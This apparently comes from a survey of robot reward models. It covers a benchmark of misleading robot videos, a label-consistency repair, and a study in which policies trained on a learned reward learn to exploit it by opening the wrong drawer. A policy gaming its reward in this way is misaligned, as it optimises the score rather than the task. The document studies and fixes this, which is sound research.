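RRM-Bench-1K, the benchmark that Liang and colleagues built, looks for recordings in which the usual cues and the task disagree. It has 1,117 videos of real robots running learned policies, covering 52 tasks and five kinds of robot. Four sets of videos each pair good attempts with misleading ones:

- **Motion without effect:** the robot wipes with an empty gripper or presses a switch that doesn't flip.
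- **Wrong destination:** the robot puts a product in the wrong basket, or breaks another condition in the instruction.
- **Lost achievement:** the robot puts a book on the shelf and later knocks the shelf over.
- **Missing view:** the camera doesn't show the decisive moment, such as an object going into a drawer.

Annotators marked when each part of the task succeeded, failed or was undone, and a program turned these marks into a score over time that falls when the robot loses progress.

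The team tested 27 evaluators: 19 specialised reward models, seven general-purpose VLMs and a model that chooses among fixed answers. They did not test Rank2Reward, RL-VLM-F, VLP or MVR, which fit scores with the Bradley-Terry model. The most similar models they tested were Robo-Dopamine, which compares two moments directly, and Robometer, for which they tested the progress estimate but not the preference output.

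Final scores worked well for choosing among finished attempts. In 28 tasks where attempts differed in how much of the task they completed, the attempt with the highest final score from GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model, was the most complete one 85% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice. All the attempts in Robometer's top-scoring tenth were fully complete. RoboReward's top tenth was 93% complete, while the top tenth from the two newer versions of Robo-Dopamine was 50% complete, hardly better than the 47% for a random selection.

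The team also checked the 34 failed attempts in the sets on motion without effect and wrong destinations, counting how many got a final score at least as high as the median for completed attempts at the same task. Under Robometer 9% did (three attempts), and under the smaller Robo-Dopamine model 56% did. So Robo-Dopamine, a comparator trained on progress, can score a failure as high as a typical success, while Robometer, which also learned from comparisons between successes and failures, rarely did. The two models differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to those comparisons alone.

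Step-by-step scores were much worse. Of the 17,381 changes in the true score from one second to the next, only 1,702 were falls. A program that always answers "rising" would be right 90% of the time, so accuracy is a poor measure here. The table instead uses F1, which combines the share of real falls that a model catches with the share of its predicted falls that are real. A model that never predicts a fall has an F1 of 0.

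| Evaluator | Output | Follows frame order | Ranks final results | F1 for falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward, 4B | grade from 1 to 5 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Robometer, 4B | progress, trained with comparisons | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Robo-Dopamine, 3B | signed change between two moments | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| RynnValue, 8B | seconds left | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| VLAC-Cut, 30B | progress at key moments | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
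| GPT-6.1 Sol | percentage complete | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Elapsed time alone | fraction of the video | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

RoboReward shows the sharpest contrast between judging finished attempts and scoring individual steps. It filters finished attempts very well, but it left its score unchanged on 73% of the steps where the true score changed, and it caught only 4% of the falls in the true score. Robo-Dopamine was at a disadvantage because the team gave it one camera's image three times instead of three different views. With the real extra cameras, its F1 for detecting falls rose from 0.20 to 0.24.

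Most specialised models predicted far too many falls. Half of the 18 that the team scored from a single camera had a lower average F1 across rises and falls than the always-rising program. General-purpose VLMs that saw a whole video at once predicted too few falls. For example, 74% of the falls that GPT-6.1 Sol predicted were real, but it caught only 24% of all real falls.

VLMs noticed drops fairly often, but those that saw the whole video caught only 0% to 6% of the falls caused by a robot putting something in the wrong place. A model can recognize a dropped cup as a setback without checking the instruction, but it needs the instruction to tell that a cup is in the wrong basket. Robometer caught 55% of the falls that followed a lost achievement, all of which a clock would miss, although those 66 falls came from only seven attempts.

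For 17 of the 27 evaluators, the scores correlated more closely with elapsed time than with the true state on most of the attempts that failed, stopped short or went backwards. This was true of 75% of such attempts for Robometer and 39% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The typical difference between the two correlations was at most 0.05, so the scores did not simply track elapsed time. The benchmark's rules may also make the models look worse at detecting falls in the true state. About half of these falls mark the end of a failed try, for which the program had granted temporary credit. A model that never raised its score for the try has nothing to lower, and the test counts that as a miss.

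In the last set of videos, hiding the decisive view made 24 of 26 evaluators less accurate. In 22 videos, the camera showed nothing relevant. Six of the seven VLMs still reported progress on 55% to 99% of the steps in these videos when they compared one moment with the next. None of the 27 evaluators signals a missing view, partly because the prompt for comparing two moments allowed only "closer" or "further" and the specialised models always return a score. These reward models can't abstain as people use them now, but it remains unclear whether a VLM would report a missing view if the prompt allowed it.

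### When scores and choices disagree

The benchmark also shows that a model's judgment depends on the method of judging. The model with fixed answers judged the same changes by comparing two moments and by scoring the whole video, and the two methods agreed on only 65% of the changes. A reward model that learns from both scores and comparisons can pick up these contradictions from its labels.

Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *TrustRoboReward*, measured how often scores and comparisons disagree in the training data for a model that scores robot videos from 1 to 5. A VLM teacher scored each video and also compared pairs of videos of the same task. In 20.15% of the pairs with both kinds of label, the video that won the comparison had the lower score. The team did the same with answers to questions about the videos, to test whether the model understands the scene or only recognises a finished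 task.

The repair keeps the comparisons and changes the scores as little as possible to match them. In the paper's example, four items, here called A, B, C and D, have scores of 2, 1, 5 and 3. The comparisons rank them B, D, A, C from worst to best, which puts the scores in the order 1, 3, 2, 5. D ranks below A but has a higher score, so the program replaces both scores with their average, 2.5, which rounds to 3, giving 1, 3, 3, 5. Averaging neighbours this way until no score decreases along the ranking minimises the sum of squared changes, before rounding.

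The repair guarantees that no reversals remain, but A and D now have equal scores although the teacher preferred A, and the team's measure doesn't count such a tie as a conflict. The repair also assumes that when a comparison and the scores disagree, the comparison is right. Wang and colleagues support this with a test of four VLMs, in which the models' pairwise choices matched human experts' rankings better than their scores did. Comparisons could still form cycles, but with at most three items per group, this happened in fewer than 1% of groups, and experts corrected those by hand.

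The model trained on the repaired labels scored 77.96% on the team's benchmark, about 10 points above RoboReward and nearly level with GPT-5 mini, the teacher. Its scores and choices agreed 71.90% of the time, compared with 57.26% for RoboReward. They still often contradicted each other, even though the training labels were perfectly consistent. VLP avoids such contradictions because its preferences come from its scores. But a model that outputs the elapsed time also never contradicts itself, so agreement between scores and choices would not show that either follows the task.

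### Training a policy against the reward

A reward only has to rank finished attempts correctly to be useful for choosing among them, but training pushes a policy toward whatever behaviour the reward overrates. In *CriticHack*, Luo and colleagues trained a policy for a simulated arm to open the middle of three drawers, once using Robometer's estimate of success as the reward and once using the simulator's own record of whether the drawer opened. The policy initially succeeded in 17.2% of attempts. In another 14.1%, it failed the task while pulling the upper drawer further out, which the team calls a wrong-object failure.

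| Reward | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward, 8B | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| Simulator's record | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

Policies from the same simulated training showed the same pattern on a real arm. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials after training on Robometer's reward, but only to 10.0% after training on the simulator's record. Success rose in both cases, so the success rate alone would suggest that Robometer's reward worked.

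Checking Robometer's overall accuracy beforehand would not have revealed the problem either. In the untrained policy's attempts, Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. When the failure involved the wrong object, this fell to 54%, little better than chance. Wrong-object failures had little effect on the overall figure because they were only about a sixth of all failures. In most of the others the robot achieved little, which made them easy to tell from successes.

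The relation behind GRAPE's loss also explains why both successes and wrong-object failures become more common here. If training holds the policy to its starting behaviour with strength β, the best policy multiplies each attempt's original probability by exp(r / β), where r is the attempt's reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all attempts, which implies an average of about 0.18 for the remaining failures.

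If we assume for simplicity that every attempt has the average score of its group and that β is 0.5, the factors are about 3.6 for successes, 3.4 for wrong-object failures and 1.4 for the rest. Successes would then rise from 17% to 30% of attempts and wrong-object failures from 14% to 23%, compared with measured values of 27% and 25% after training. Wrong-object failures grow because they score above the average attempt, even though successes score highest. Both groups replace attempts that achieved little. The calculation is approximate, since training can also produce behaviour that the starting policy never showed.

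The team turned this into a check to run before training. They let the starting policy make a few hundred attempts, label the wrong-object failures, and compare their average score with that of the attempts they compete with. If the failures score higher, the check predicts that training will make them more common. On a second task, stacking a red cube beside a decoy, it predicted an increase in wrong-object stacks in one of three arrangements. Training on Robometer raised them from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two. The check's predictions held in all nine studies, and seven of the predictions were made before training. The check takes 120 to 512 attempts, while one training run uses 5,040, but it only covers kinds of failure that someone has thought to label.

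Gentler training doesn't help much, because wrong-object failures grew at every stage as the policy moved away from its starting point. The team changed the reward instead. After each simulated attempt, the program puts every object that the instruction doesn't mention back where it started, renders the scene again and scores the new images with Robometer, so an open upper drawer no longer counts as progress. With this reward, success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same as with the simulator's own record. On the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82%, with no wrong-object stacks.

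A control in which the program rendered the images again without moving anything back still produced the original problem, so the improvement comes from resetting the objects. Setting the reward to zero whenever another object moved failed on the drawer task, because successful attempts often nudge the other drawers too. Policies trained in simulation with the repair also did better on the real arm, where 10.8% of trials ended in a wrong-object failure, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on the unchanged reward. The repair needs a simulator in which a program can move objects after the fact, so it can't be used by a robot that practises only in the real world. It also wouldn't catch the lid that hits the bowl, because there the robot moves the right object in the wrong way.
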